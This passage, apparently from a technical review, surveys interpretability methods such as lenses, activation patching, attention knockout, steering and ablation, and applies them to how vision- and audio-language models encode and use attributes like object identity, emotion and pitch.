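Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the result is as close as possible to the model's final output. It doesn't use the correct labels, so it doesn't push the tuned lens to learn an attribute that the model itself doesn't use. The tuned lens therefore predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but it may be worse at revealing use failures. If the later layers ignore an attribute, the tuned lens can match their output without preserving that attribute.

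*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model itself to decode a hidden state into words. The method saves one hidden state from the original prompt, then runs a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is", with the saved state replacing the hidden state at X. If the saved state came from the name of a country and the model completes the sentence with the right capital, the capital was recoverable from that state. The logit lens is a special case in which the saved state goes straight into the last layer.

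Patchscopes can reveal what the logit lens misses in early layers. As a model processed the last word of "Alexander the Great", Patchscopes produced descriptions of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and described Alexander only in later layers. Across twelve tests of facts and common sense, the method clearly beat trained probes on six and roughly matched them on five.

The model can also supply information that the saved state didn't contain, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examines nouns that a model already associates with one attribute, such as a colour, without any context. According to Gong and colleagues, these associations can override what the inserted state carries. If an image showed a green banana and a Patchscope returned "yellow", the error could come from the hidden state or from the model's association of bananas with yellow.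 This ambiguity makes it harder to separate perception from language priors.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces the missing layers with their average effect. Gong and colleagues give the definition:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,x}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad p_i^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(J_l\, h_i^{(l)})\right)$$

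The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $l$ would change the final hidden state at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The expectation averages this over many positions and prompts $x$. If $J_l$ were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the logit lens. Estimating $J_l$ requires unlabelled prompts but no training of the model.

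Including later positions matters for images and sound. A model rarely has to produce a word at an image token, but the information in that token may affect a word much later in the sequence. However, averaging can dilute an effect that occurs only when someone asks a particular question. According to *U-Space* (2026), the Jacobian lens gives its clearest readings from about a third of the way up the network until shortly before the end, where hidden states mainly reflect the model's next word. A variant called the R-lens computes the derivatives differently and gives cleaner results in earlier layers.

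### Words at image positions

In ordinary text, training pushes every position towards the next word, but LLaVA-1.5 was not trained to predict anything at image positions, so it is not obvious that the logit lens should work there. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested it on 170 photographs, each with a fairly large object. In the best layer for each image (on average, layer 25.7 of 33), the object's name was the top word at 23.7% of the positions that covered the object. In Qwen2-VL-2B the figure was 6.5%.

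These percentages understate how often the lens output was correct, because they count only the object's name as a match. Positions on a patterned sweater, for example, gave fragments such as "diam", probably the start of "diamond", which correctly describes the pattern.

Neo and colleagues also checked where the object information was by replacing image tokens with an average token before they entered the language model. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, the model lost 87% of its correct answers to questions such as "What is on the bed?". It lost none when they replaced 40 random tokens. When they blocked attention from the object's tokens to the answer position, performance fell most when they did so in the middle-to-late layers.

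Not every word that the lens reveals affects the model's output, though. In a photograph of apples, numbers that might have been a count appeared at background positions. Replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens. Neo and colleagues suspect that the numbers were a by-product of the language model's processing.

The logit lens often gives low readings even when an image token holds recognisable content. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states at image tokens with hidden states that the same language model produces for words in nearly three million captions. The closest matches serve as descriptions, so a patch on a tower might match "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five descriptions fitted the patch or the image. Across 15 models,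 it found a fitting description for 68% of tokens with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

Part of this gap may come from the captions, which consist mostly of words for visible things, whereas the logit lens draws on the whole vocabulary, including punctuation and word fragments. But Krojer and colleagues also show a case in which the logit lens gave a plausible next word rather than a word for the patch itself. In an image of written text, LatentLens matched one patch to "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato". Anyone checking the logit lens output for "couch" would have scored that patch as a failure.

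An informal experiment from July 2026 applied the Jacobian lens to object hallucination in the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The experimenter asked the model whether there was a lamp in each of 39 photographs without one, and it answered yes every time. It also answered yes every time the object it was asked about was present, so its answers did not depend on the image.

The image tokens did distinguish the two cases. The names of objects in the photographs had a median rank of 16 among the 32,000 vocabulary entries, the absent lamp ranked 111th, and absent objects that the question didn't mention ranked 430th. The question came before the image, which probably explains why mentioning the lamp raised its rank. When the experimenter asked a choice question instead, such as "a lamp or a dog?", the model answered correctly 77 times out of 78, counting "Dalmatian" as "dog".

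This looks like a use failure that depends on the form of the question. The experimenter also swapped the "dog" and "cat" components of the hidden states, which made the model describe a Dalmatian as a cat with black and white spots. The experiment covered only one old model and 13 kinds of object, and it has not been peer-reviewed.

The plain logit lens also separated present from absent objects, so the main result didn't depend on the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens made a difference only inside the vision encoder, which has no vocabulary. There the logit lens performed at chance, while the Jacobian lens gave a weak signal for the right word from about layer 10 of 24, once each word's average score was subtracted.

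### Words at sound positions

Fan and colleagues studied Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, whose language model has 48 layers. Only 4% to 30% of the audio positions showed a relevant word in the middle layers. Averaging over positions would have hidden this signal, so they took the best rank that each answer's first token reached at any audio position and in any layer of a chosen band. On one clip that the model failed to transcribe, the lens showed "water" and "gate" at neighbouring positions, then "scandal", "president" and "Nixon". On another clip, of a sarcastic voice, it showed "frustration", a word that was in neither the question nor the model's caption of the clip.

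Fan and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and the lens might favour some answers whatever the recording contained. They tested for this bias on 140 clips by changing the sound but not the question or answers. The model received the real clip, a different clip of the same category, or silence. The table gives the percentage of correct choices among the four answers, balanced so that guessing gives 25%.

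| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (before 17) | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17 to 38) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late (after 38) | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

In the early layers, real sound was hardly better than silence, so the recording can't account for most of the 41.0%. Fan and colleagues call this a text prior. But the audio comes before the question, so the audio positions can't attend to the printed answers, and the prior must be a general preference for certain words.

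They conclude that the influence of sound separates most cleanly from the prior in the middle layers, where results with silent input fall to chance. That conclusion depends on the comparison with silent input, which also had fewer audio positions and so fewer chances for a high best rank. Compared with the different clips, which had nearly as many positions as the real ones, real sound had an advantage of 7.8 points in the middle layers and 22.6 points in the late layers. Sound affects the reading in both comparisons, but the layers where it has the most effect differ between them.

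Fan and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information at the audio positions. They took ten clips that the model answered correctly with sound and incorrectly without it, and copied the hidden states at the audio positions from the run with sound into the run without it. Copying them in the early layers restored all ten correct answers, and copying them in the middle layers restored nine. Copying them in the late layers restored none, because by then the answer no longer depended on the audio positions. Yet the lens chose correctly most often in these late layers.

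Deleting only the first layer lowered accuracy over 40 clips by 65 points, but deleting any other single layer before the last never lowered it by more than 10. The middle layers may still contribute, because the others can make up for the loss of any one of them. On a clip about the Kennedy assassination, deleting either of the first two layers stopped "assassination" from appearing at the audio positions, while deleting the last layer prevented the model from giving a valid answer.

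In the middle layers, 38.5% of the real words that ranked first at audio positions were Chinese, although the clips and questions were in English. A score based only on the English word "music" would miss a layer where the Chinese word for "music" ranked higher.

### Low readings and low probe scores

A low reading does not prove that the hidden states lack the information. At the input to Qwen3-Omni's language model, the readings for real sound and silence were indistinguishable. Yet sound enters the language model only at that point, so the hidden states there must contain everything about the sound that the model later uses to answer.

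A low linear probe score is stronger evidence of an encoding failure than a low logit lens score, if the probe is applied to the same positions and has enough training data. This is because the probe can learn the lens's fixed weights or better ones.

If the probe succeeds where the lens fails, the hidden state contains the attribute but doesn't favour the right label word. Later layers may convert the attribute into a form that does, the model may never convert it, or the state may already favour a synonym or a translation. Tracking the lens reading through later layers can help separate these cases, but a reading that stays low to the end is compatible with both an encoding failure and a use failure.

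At the last layer, applying the lens to the answer position gives the model's own output. For InternVL3.5's blinker question, it would only repeat the model's chance-level answers, whereas the probe revealed a use failure. The lens is more helpful at the same position a few layers earlier. If it favours the correct label there and a wrong one at the end, later layers probably outweighed the attribute, though drift between layers could produce the same pattern.

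## Testing causes by changing hidden states

Probes and lenses only read hidden states, so researchers have to change those states to test whether an attribute affects the answer. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues trained probes on the Whisper encoder inside Qwen2-Audio. The best probe identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, while Qwen2-Audio's answers were 87.8% correct. The encoder evidently holds information about gender that some answers don't reflect, but even the correct answers may depend on a different cue from the one the probe used.

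A readable attribute has no effect if later layers ignore the direction that carries it. Suppose the next step multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and anger shifts $h$ by a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

A probe could detect anger perfectly, yet the result of this step would be the same for angry and calm voices.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. It takes three runs:

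1. In the clean run, the model processes the original input, such as an angry voice, and the researcher saves its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes an input without the attribute, such as a calm voice.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with the saved one.

Repeating the third run for each layer and position shows where restoring a state brings the answer back. Many papers call this causal tracing, though some use that name only when the corruption is random noise.

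Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, measure the effect as a recovery rate, where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer:

$$RR = \frac{P_{patched} - P_{corrupted}}{P_{clean} - P_{corrupted}}$$

If the correct answer has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.20 in the corrupted run and 0.65 after one state is restored, the patch recovers (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 75% of the effect.

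Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to measure the difference between the two answers' scores before softmax. Adding 2 to a score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If the example has only two possible answers, patching raises the score difference from −1.39 to 0.62. The difference in the clean run is 1.39, so patching recovers 72% of the gap.

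A patch that only damages the model can still score well on both measures. If a patch destroyed all information about the voice and left the two answers equally likely, the probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.20 to 0.50, an apparent recovery of 50%. Patching in a state from an unrelated recording shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

The formula also limits which inputs researchers can study. Chen and colleagues exclude recordings that the model gets wrong in the clean run, so their maps describe successful recognition. To investigate a failure, a researcher could take states from a recording that the model recognises and copy them into the run on a closely matched recording that it doesn't recognise.

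### Sufficient and necessary states

Putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results.

Suppose two attention heads, which are attention units within a layer, both carry information about the speaker's emotion to the answer position. If either head is enough, restoring one brings back the correct answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If both are necessary, perhaps because one carries pitch and the other speed, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting one makes the answer wrong. A researcher who ran only one test would miss both heads in one of these cases.

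A sufficient state may come after the point where the model recognises the attribute, because it contains the results of all earlier processing. Restoring the final hidden state at the answer position always recovers 100%, since the first word of the answer depends only on that state. The earliest layer at which a patch at that position starts to work is more informative.

### Choosing the corrupted input

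Random noise is an easy way to corrupt an input, but it can push the model into states that real inputs never produce. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested noise against replacing a key word with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". When they traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect of patching was two to five times higher with noise. In GPT-2 small, noise made a helpful attention head look harmful. They suspect that noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms, but don't claim that all results with noise are wrong.

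Some studies still use noise for images. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds strong Gaussian noise to all the visual tokens. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) instead uses pairs of natural-looking images that differ in meaning. These counterfactual pairs make the result more specific, because a patch can only restore what differs between the two inputs.

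Chen and colleagues use silence as their corrupted sound and argue that it is neutral. But silence removes the words, the voice and the emotion together, so a patch may work partly because it restores speech, whatever the emotion. Speech recognisers such as Whisper also sometimes transcribe non-speech sound as fluent sentences, so a model may not treat silence as an absence of information. The same speaker saying the same sentence calmly would be a better comparison for anger.

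### Blocking attention between positions

Blocking attention can reveal the route that an attribute takes from one position to another. Geva and colleagues introduced this method, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They set the attention weight between two chosen positions to zero and measured how much the prediction worsened.

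Blocking connections in one layer may have little effect if the next layer can move the same information. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) therefore blocks them in several neighbouring layers at once and slides this window through the network. In its text model, blocking harmed predictions of facts most when the window fell within layers 10 to 20. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses windows of four layers and adds a control that blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers. Without this control, a drop in performance could just mean that these layers are sensitive to any interference.

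If blocking attention from the answer position to the image tokens changes nothing, information about the attribute may still be reaching the answer position through the question tokens. To test this, the researcher also has to block attention from the question tokens to the image tokens.

### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a chosen direction $d$ to a hidden state:

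$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The direction often comes from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average hidden states of two classes. If adding the "angry" direction makes the model answer "angry", it is tempting to conclude that the model normally uses this direction to recognise anger. However, a large enough edit can produce almost any answer. At the last layer, ignoring normalisation, the score difference between words $a$ and $b$ changes by

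$$\alpha\,(w_a - w_b) \cdot d$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the words' rows in the output matrix. Unless $d$ is exactly perpendicular to $w_a - w_b$, some value of $\alpha$ will make $a$ beat $b$.

Steering with random directions of equal size is a useful check. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered a small Qwen text model from English to Chinese, and the share of Chinese in its output reached 0.994, compared with only 0.027 for random directions of the same length. One random direction isn't enough, because it can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two strengths reported.

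Failed steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't use an attribute, because the best direction for reading the attribute may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one dimension of the hidden state holds anger plus loudness, and another holds loudness alone. The best probe for anger subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Steering with these weights raises the first dimension but also lowers the second, which anger never does in real recordings.

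This mismatch also appears in real models. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the direction that best separated the classes in a Llama text model steered it poorly and caused refusals and repetition. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) found that a method that could read concepts in vision-language models was very poor at steering them. In the same paper, steering with ordinary linear probes flipped about 6% of yes-or-no answers about unrelated attributes.

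A steering result can pass several of these checks and still be misleading. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. A probe on the answer position was 94% accurate, while the model answered 59% of questions correctly. Amplifying the vertical signal in layers 20 to 24 raised the model's accuracy to 79%. The same edit in layers 2 to 6 had no effect, and accuracy on left-right questions hardly changed. It looked as if the model had failed to use information it already had, and steering had repaired that failure.

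Liao and colleagues then replaced every image with a grey rectangle. Steering still improved accuracy by 19 points, compared with 21 for the real images, so it could not have been unlocking visual knowledge. They attribute the probe's 94% to the model's preference for "above", but that can't fully explain it, because a constant preference would be right on at most 69% of these questions. The probe must have relied on something that varies between questions, such as the objects' names or visual information that the model doesn't use. Testing the probe on the grey images would help to separate these explanations.

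### Ablation, backups and hidden pathways

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. The component can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The average is often better, since the component may never output zero in normal use.

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance if other components compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a text-model study in which this compensation offset about 70% of the ablation's effect. The remaining 30% was still detectable, but a researcher who checked only whether the answer changed could easily miss it. Ablating several candidates together can expose backup components, but it also causes more general damage.

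An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often produce hidden states unlike any the model produces naturally. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also make the model produce the expected answer through such a pathway.

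Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting pathways in four text models that stayed inactive on every normal test prompt. They then trained interventions to change the models' answers on a pronoun task, and 81% to 100% of the successful ones worked mainly through the planted pathways. Measuring how far the edited state lay from natural states did not reliably identify these cases. They found almost no sign of the problem in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, so how often it occurs in practice is uncertain. The risk is probably greatest when researchers optimise an edit to produce a particular answer.

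### Emotion-sensitive neurons in three audio models

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, combined ablation with steering. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on three emotional speech datasets (IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast). Each test set had the same number of recordings for each of five emotions. The models chose an emotion from a numbered list, and the numbering changed for every recording so that a preference for one number couldn't favour one emotion.

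Inside each MLP of the language model, a gate controls how much each neuron contributes. For every neuron, the researchers calculated $P^{(e)}$, the share of token positions at which its gate was positive for emotion $e$. They used only recordings that the model had classified correctly, and compared four ways of selecting neurons:

- Activation probability picks neurons with the highest $P^{(e)}$.
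- Activation entropy picks neurons whose activity is concentrated on few emotions.
- Mean activation difference picks neurons whose $P^{(e)}$ is furthest from their average over all emotions.
- Contrastive activation margin picks neurons with the largest gap between their top emotion and the runner-up.

A neuron that is active 90% of the time for every emotion scores 0.90 on activation probability but zero on mean difference and margin. A neuron that is active 60% of the time for anger and 20% for each of the other four emotions has a mean difference of 0.32 and a margin of 0.40 for anger. Mean difference and margin therefore rank the second neuron higher because it distinguishes anger from the other emotions.

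For each emotion, Zhao and colleagues took the top 0.5% of neurons and either set their gates to zero or amplified them. They measured accuracy on the emotion used to select the neurons and on the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the contrastive margin, averaged over the three collections.

| Model | Zeroed: same emotion | Zeroed: other emotions | Zeroed: random neurons | Amplified: same emotion | Amplified: other emotions |
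|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −13.50 | +1.75 | +0.32 | +2.73 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-Audio | −11.65 | +0.44 | −0.51 | +1.94 | −0.39 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −14.63 | +0.70 | −0.13 | +3.35 | −0.72 |

Zeroing random neurons had little effect, but the random neurons were spread evenly across the layers, while the selected ones were clustered. Performance on the other emotions is a stronger control, because zeroing the selected neurons barely reduced it. By contrast, zeroing neurons chosen by activation probability lowered Audio Flamingo 3's scores by about 35 points on every emotion, which suggests general damage.

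The selected neurons influence the answers but aren't strictly necessary. Qwen2.5-Omni averaged about 46% accuracy before the edit and lost 13.5 points, so it still answered about a third of the questions correctly. Other neurons, or parts of the network outside the MLPs, must also contribute.

Amplification didn't make the models better at recognising emotion overall. They chose the target emotion more often, which raised accuracy when that emotion was correct but lowered it otherwise. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the average change over all five emotions was (2.73 − 4 × 0.60)/5 = 0.07 points, and for the other two models it was also below 0.1. When Zhao and colleagues amplified neurons without first specifying an emotion, the results were mixed, and Kimi-Audio did slightly worse.

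It is also unclear whether these neurons respond to the sound of anger or to the model's decision that a voice is angry, because the model classified every recording used for selection correctly. Recordings that the model misclassified could separate the two. If a neuron were active for angry voices that the model labeled sad, it would be more likely to carry information about the sound.

The neurons clustered in layer 0, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22 of the 28-layer language models. This shows where activity differs most between emotions. To learn which cluster matters most for the answer, researchers would have to zero each one separately.

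## What encoders and connectors keep and lose

Emotion-sensitive neurons in a language model can respond only to what the encoder and connector pass on. What an encoder passes on depends partly on what its training rewarded.

### What each training goal rewards

A network trained to transcribe speech has the same target whether the speaker whispers a sentence or laughs through it. The training loss therefore doesn't reward keeping the speaking style, but it doesn't penalise it either, as long as the words stay readable. Some knowledge of style may even help, because a whisper has no pitch and an encoder probably has to treat it differently from ordinary speech to recognise the same vowels.

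Whisper-large-v2 was trained only to transcribe speech, but its encoder keeps most of the style information that a probe can find. When Koduru and colleagues probed it for seven speaking styles, accuracy peaked at 83.5% in layer 24 and was still 81.6% at the last layer, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

Encoders that learn by matching images to text, such as CLIP, get a different reward. For an image vector $x_i$ and the vector $t_i$ of its own caption, the image side of the loss is

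$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(x_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all the captions in the training batch, and $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences. Encoding an attribute lowers this loss only if it helps pick out the right caption. If captions say "a dog on a beach" and never mention which way the dog faces, encoding that direction doesn't lower the loss.

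A third kind of encoder is trained to compress sound so that a decoder can rebuild the waveform. It has to keep the voice, the loudness and the background noise, so comparing it with Whisper is a good way to test the suspicion that Whisper discards them. Jo and colleagues compared two Whisper encoders with three reconstruction encoders (EnCodec, DAC-VAE and WavTokenizer), attaching each to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B, through a separately trained connector. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on the encoders, in per cent.

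| Task | Guessing | Whisper-Small | Whisper-Tiny | EnCodec | DAC-VAE | WavTokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (CREMA-D) | 16.7 | 59 | 57 | 30 | 29 | 34 |
| Coughs, laughter, sighs (VocalSound) | 16.7 | 88 | 83 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| Street sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 10.0 | 90 | 86 | 70 | 52 | 34 |
| Music genre (GTZAN) | 10.0 | 84 | 82 | 66 | 58 | 47 |
| Instrument family (NSynth) | 11.1 | 97 | 90 | 61 | 56 | 38 |
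| Average of 15 tasks | | 83.3 | 79.5 | 62.4 | 54.7 | 46.3 |

The Whisper encoders did better even on musical instruments, which have nothing to do with transcription. They also led at recognising emotion and describing sounds when tested as part of the full model.

The reconstruction encoders probably hold more information about the sound, but in a form that a linear probe can't use as easily. Size doesn't explain the gap, because EnCodec and Whisper-Tiny have about the same number of parameters. But the encoders differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training goal. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that transcription training removes everything except the words.

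### What a connector can do

Qwen2-Audio has about the simplest possible connector, a single matrix $W$ that turns each 1,280-dimensional encoder vector $h$ into a 4,096-dimensional one. If the columns of $W$ are linearly independent, every linear probe on the encoder's output has an exact equivalent after the connector. For a probe with weights $u$, the equivalent weights are

$$u' = W(W^\top W)^{-1}u, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad u'^\top W h = u^\top h$$

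In principle, then, this connector can't make a linearly readable attribute unreadable, but it can stretch some directions and shrink others. If it shrank the direction for anger a thousandfold, the information would still be there, but the language model would hardly respond to it, and a probe with few training examples might miss it.

Measurements by Koduru and colleagues are consistent with this. At Qwen2-Audio's connector, the CKA similarity between speaking styles fell from about 0.95 to 0.60, so the layout of the hidden states changed a lot. Probe accuracy peaked at 82.0% in the encoder, at layer 20 of 33, and was 78.5% after the connector. Some of that 3.5-point drop may have occurred in the encoder's later layers, before the connector.

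They also retrained this connector to make style easier to read and content harder, but the balance between words and voice in the model's answers hardly changed. They conclude that a linear map can't separate style from content when the two share dimensions. But style was already readable after the original connector, so the retraining had little to fix.

Connectors with more layers can do some of the encoder's work. Jo and colleagues' connector first maps the encoder's vectors to 512 dimensions. For Whisper-Small, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, this discards at least 256 independent directions. Four transformer layers follow, and their attention lets the vector for each moment include information from earlier moments. On tasks other than transcription, probe accuracy was higher at the connector than at the encoder.

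The connector can't have added information about the sound. But it was trained on a mixture of transcription (65% of examples), sound descriptions (25%) and emotion labels (10%), so training rewarded it for bringing out information beyond the words.

### Squeezing speech into text embeddings

A connector can also be restricted to the language model's own vocabulary. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built one called C-Gate between a frozen Whisper-large-v3 encoder and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each pooled stretch of speech $t$, it scores all 152,064 entries in the model's table of token vectors and picks the 16 with the highest scores. Its output is a weighted average of their vectors $E_v$:

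$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_{v \in S_t} \alpha_{t,v} E_v, \qquad \alpha_{t,v} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{v \in S_t}\alpha_{t,v} = 1$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of 16 selected entries. The token vectors stay fixed, and their average enters the language model unchanged.

C-Gate's results suggest that an interface made of text vectors can carry more than words. After joint training on transcription, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning, the model named the right emotion for 84.3% of test recordings from eight collections. It also got 3.98% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 8.42% on the harder ones.

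The mixture weights were nearly uniform, so they carried little information, much less than the choice of tokens. A linear probe given only the identities of the tokens C-Gate had selected could identify emotion at least as well as one trained on the averaged encoder states. Training did not tie the selected tokens to the words spoken, so the selection could also encode the voice.

The code has plenty of room. The number of ways to choose 16 entries from 152,064 gives

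$$\log_2 \binom{152064}{16} \approx 231 \text{ bits}$$

for each step, even if all the weights are equal. C-Gate therefore restricts the form of the signal far more than the amount of information it can hold.

Hsu and colleagues split the emotion collections by recording, so the same speaker can appear in both training and test sets, and accuracy on new speakers may be lower. They also trained the attention weights in 24 of the language model's 28 layers, so an unmodified language model might not be able to read emotion from these mixtures.

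### Clips whose words contradict the voice

The case that encoders and connectors do lose attributes comes mainly from *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026). Its benchmark, VoxParadox, has 2,000 synthetic clips, 200 for each of ten tasks. In every clip, what is said about the voice is false. For example, a speaker who sounds sad says they are happy, or five different speakers say there are only three of them. The possible answers include both the true attribute and the one stated in the clip.

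Four of the tasks concern pitch, volume, speed and vocal range. For these, the researchers made low, medium and high versions of one spoken sentence and joined them in random order. The model has to identify the order. The other tasks cover age, gender, emotion, intonation, speaker identity and the number of speakers.

Twelve models averaged 15.3% correct and chose the claimed answer 64.3% of the time. GPT-4o Audio followed the words most often, in 81.6% of clips. In a check on 200 clips, human listeners gave the correct answer 80.9% of the time, but only about 60% of the time on age and emotion.

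Audio Flamingo 2 did best, with 30.9%, but most of its lead comes from the gender task, where it got 99%. It got 0% on emotion. Without gender, its average drops to 23.3%, compared with 17.6% for Audio Flamingo 3, whose encoder is based on Whisper. Pang and colleagues suggest that Audio Flamingo 2 leads partly because of its CLAP-type encoder, which learns by matching sounds to text descriptions.

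To find where information about the attributes was lost, the researchers probed Audio Flamingo 3 at every second layer. They averaged the hidden states over time and trained a small neural network for each task and layer, using ten-fold cross-validation. For the pitch, volume, speed and range tasks, accuracy was highest in early or middle encoder layers and lower at the last encoder layer. It often dropped again between the encoder and the language model. The probes were still far more accurate than the model's answers.

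The curves hardly changed with linear probes or deeper networks. Qwen2-Audio showed the same two patterns, and so did Audio Flamingo 3 on tasks built from VoxCeleb2, a collection of natural speech. CLAP, which the researchers probed as a separate encoder, was the exception. Its accuracy stayed level or rose towards the last layer.

Pang and colleagues state in their conference slides that the transcription objective discards paralinguistic information. This may not be the whole explanation, because in their own results HuBERT, which learned to predict hidden stretches of speech without transcripts, lost accuracy with depth in the same way as the Whisper-based encoders.

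A small intervention gave the diagnosis some support. When the researchers passed features from encoder layers 5 and 15 to the language model alongside the usual ones, and trained only the added connectors, accuracy rose from 17.4% to 19.8%. The middle-layer features helped, but they added little that the unchanged language model could use. The researchers' final repair also retrains the language model, and it raises accuracy far more.

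### Why the audio studies disagree

The three audio studies describe the same part of the network quite differently.

| | Pang and colleagues | Jo and colleagues | Koduru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Ten voice tasks, four of them about the order of segments | Emotion, digits, vocal and street sounds, music | Seven speaking styles |
| Models with a language model | Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio | Five purpose-built models | Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Chroma-4B |
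| Probe accuracy within the encoder | Falls in late layers for pitch, volume, speed and range | Best for the Whisper encoders | Peaks in late layers |
| Probe accuracy at the connector | Often drops | Rises on non-transcription tasks | A few points below the encoder's peak |

Differences between models can't be the full explanation, because two of the studies tested the same model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. Information about pitch and volume peaks in its early-to-middle encoder layers in one study, while information about style peaks at layer 20 of 33 in the other. Both studies averaged the hidden states over time, so the main remaining differences are the attribute measured and the recordings used.

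The choice of attribute matters because of the averaging. A speaker who whispers usually does so for the whole recording, and the average preserves that. The order of three segments is another matter. Suppose the segments have equal length, and their average states are $a$ for low pitch, $b$ for medium and $c$ for high. Then low-medium-high and high-low-medium give the same result:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c) = \tfrac{1}{3}(c+a+b)$$

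A probe on the averaged states can recover the order of the segments only if the states also depend on each segment's position in the clip. They do to some extent, because encoders add position signals and attention mixes the segments. If these traces of order fade in the deeper layers, probe accuracy falls even if the pitch at each moment can be decoded as well as before. Averaging is therefore least suited to the tasks that gave Pang and colleagues their clearest evidence of loss. Averaging each segment separately and joining the results before probing would show whether pitch itself disappears.

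In some of the other VoxParadox tasks, by contrast, a probe can succeed without any information about the voice. In the gender task, every male voice claims to be female and every female voice claims to be male, so a probe that picked up only the words could learn to predict the opposite of the claimed gender. The same shortcut works in the emotion task, which pairs happy with sad and angry with neutral. It can't account for the whole gap between the probes and the model's answers, because the probes are also more accurate on VoxCeleb2, where speakers don't make such claims. The VoxCeleb2 comparison tasks use the same joined segments, though, so they don't solve the averaging problem.

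Connector design probably explains much of the rest. In Qwen2-Audio, a drop at the connector is unlikely to be a real loss, because a matrix with independent columns preserves all the information available to a linear probe. With only 180 training clips per VoxParadox probe, the connector's 4,096 rescaled dimensions may be harder to learn from than the encoder's 1,280. The four-layer connector in the other study could rearrange the signal and was trained on emotion and sound descriptions, so a rise in that model is compatible with a drop in Qwen2-Audio.

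Jo and colleagues add that the language model largely keeps the gain from the connector. But in their figures for Whisper-Tiny, the probe scored lower at the language model's last layer than at the encoder. Its score went from 90% to 67.7% on instrument families, from 82% to 72.5% on music genre, and from 86% to 74.5% on street sounds. The two sets of figures probably come from different samples, since the model's answers on the IEMOCAP emotion recordings were 53% correct in one and 79.5% in the other. The attributes clearly remain readable at the last layer, but the figures don't establish that nothing was lost.

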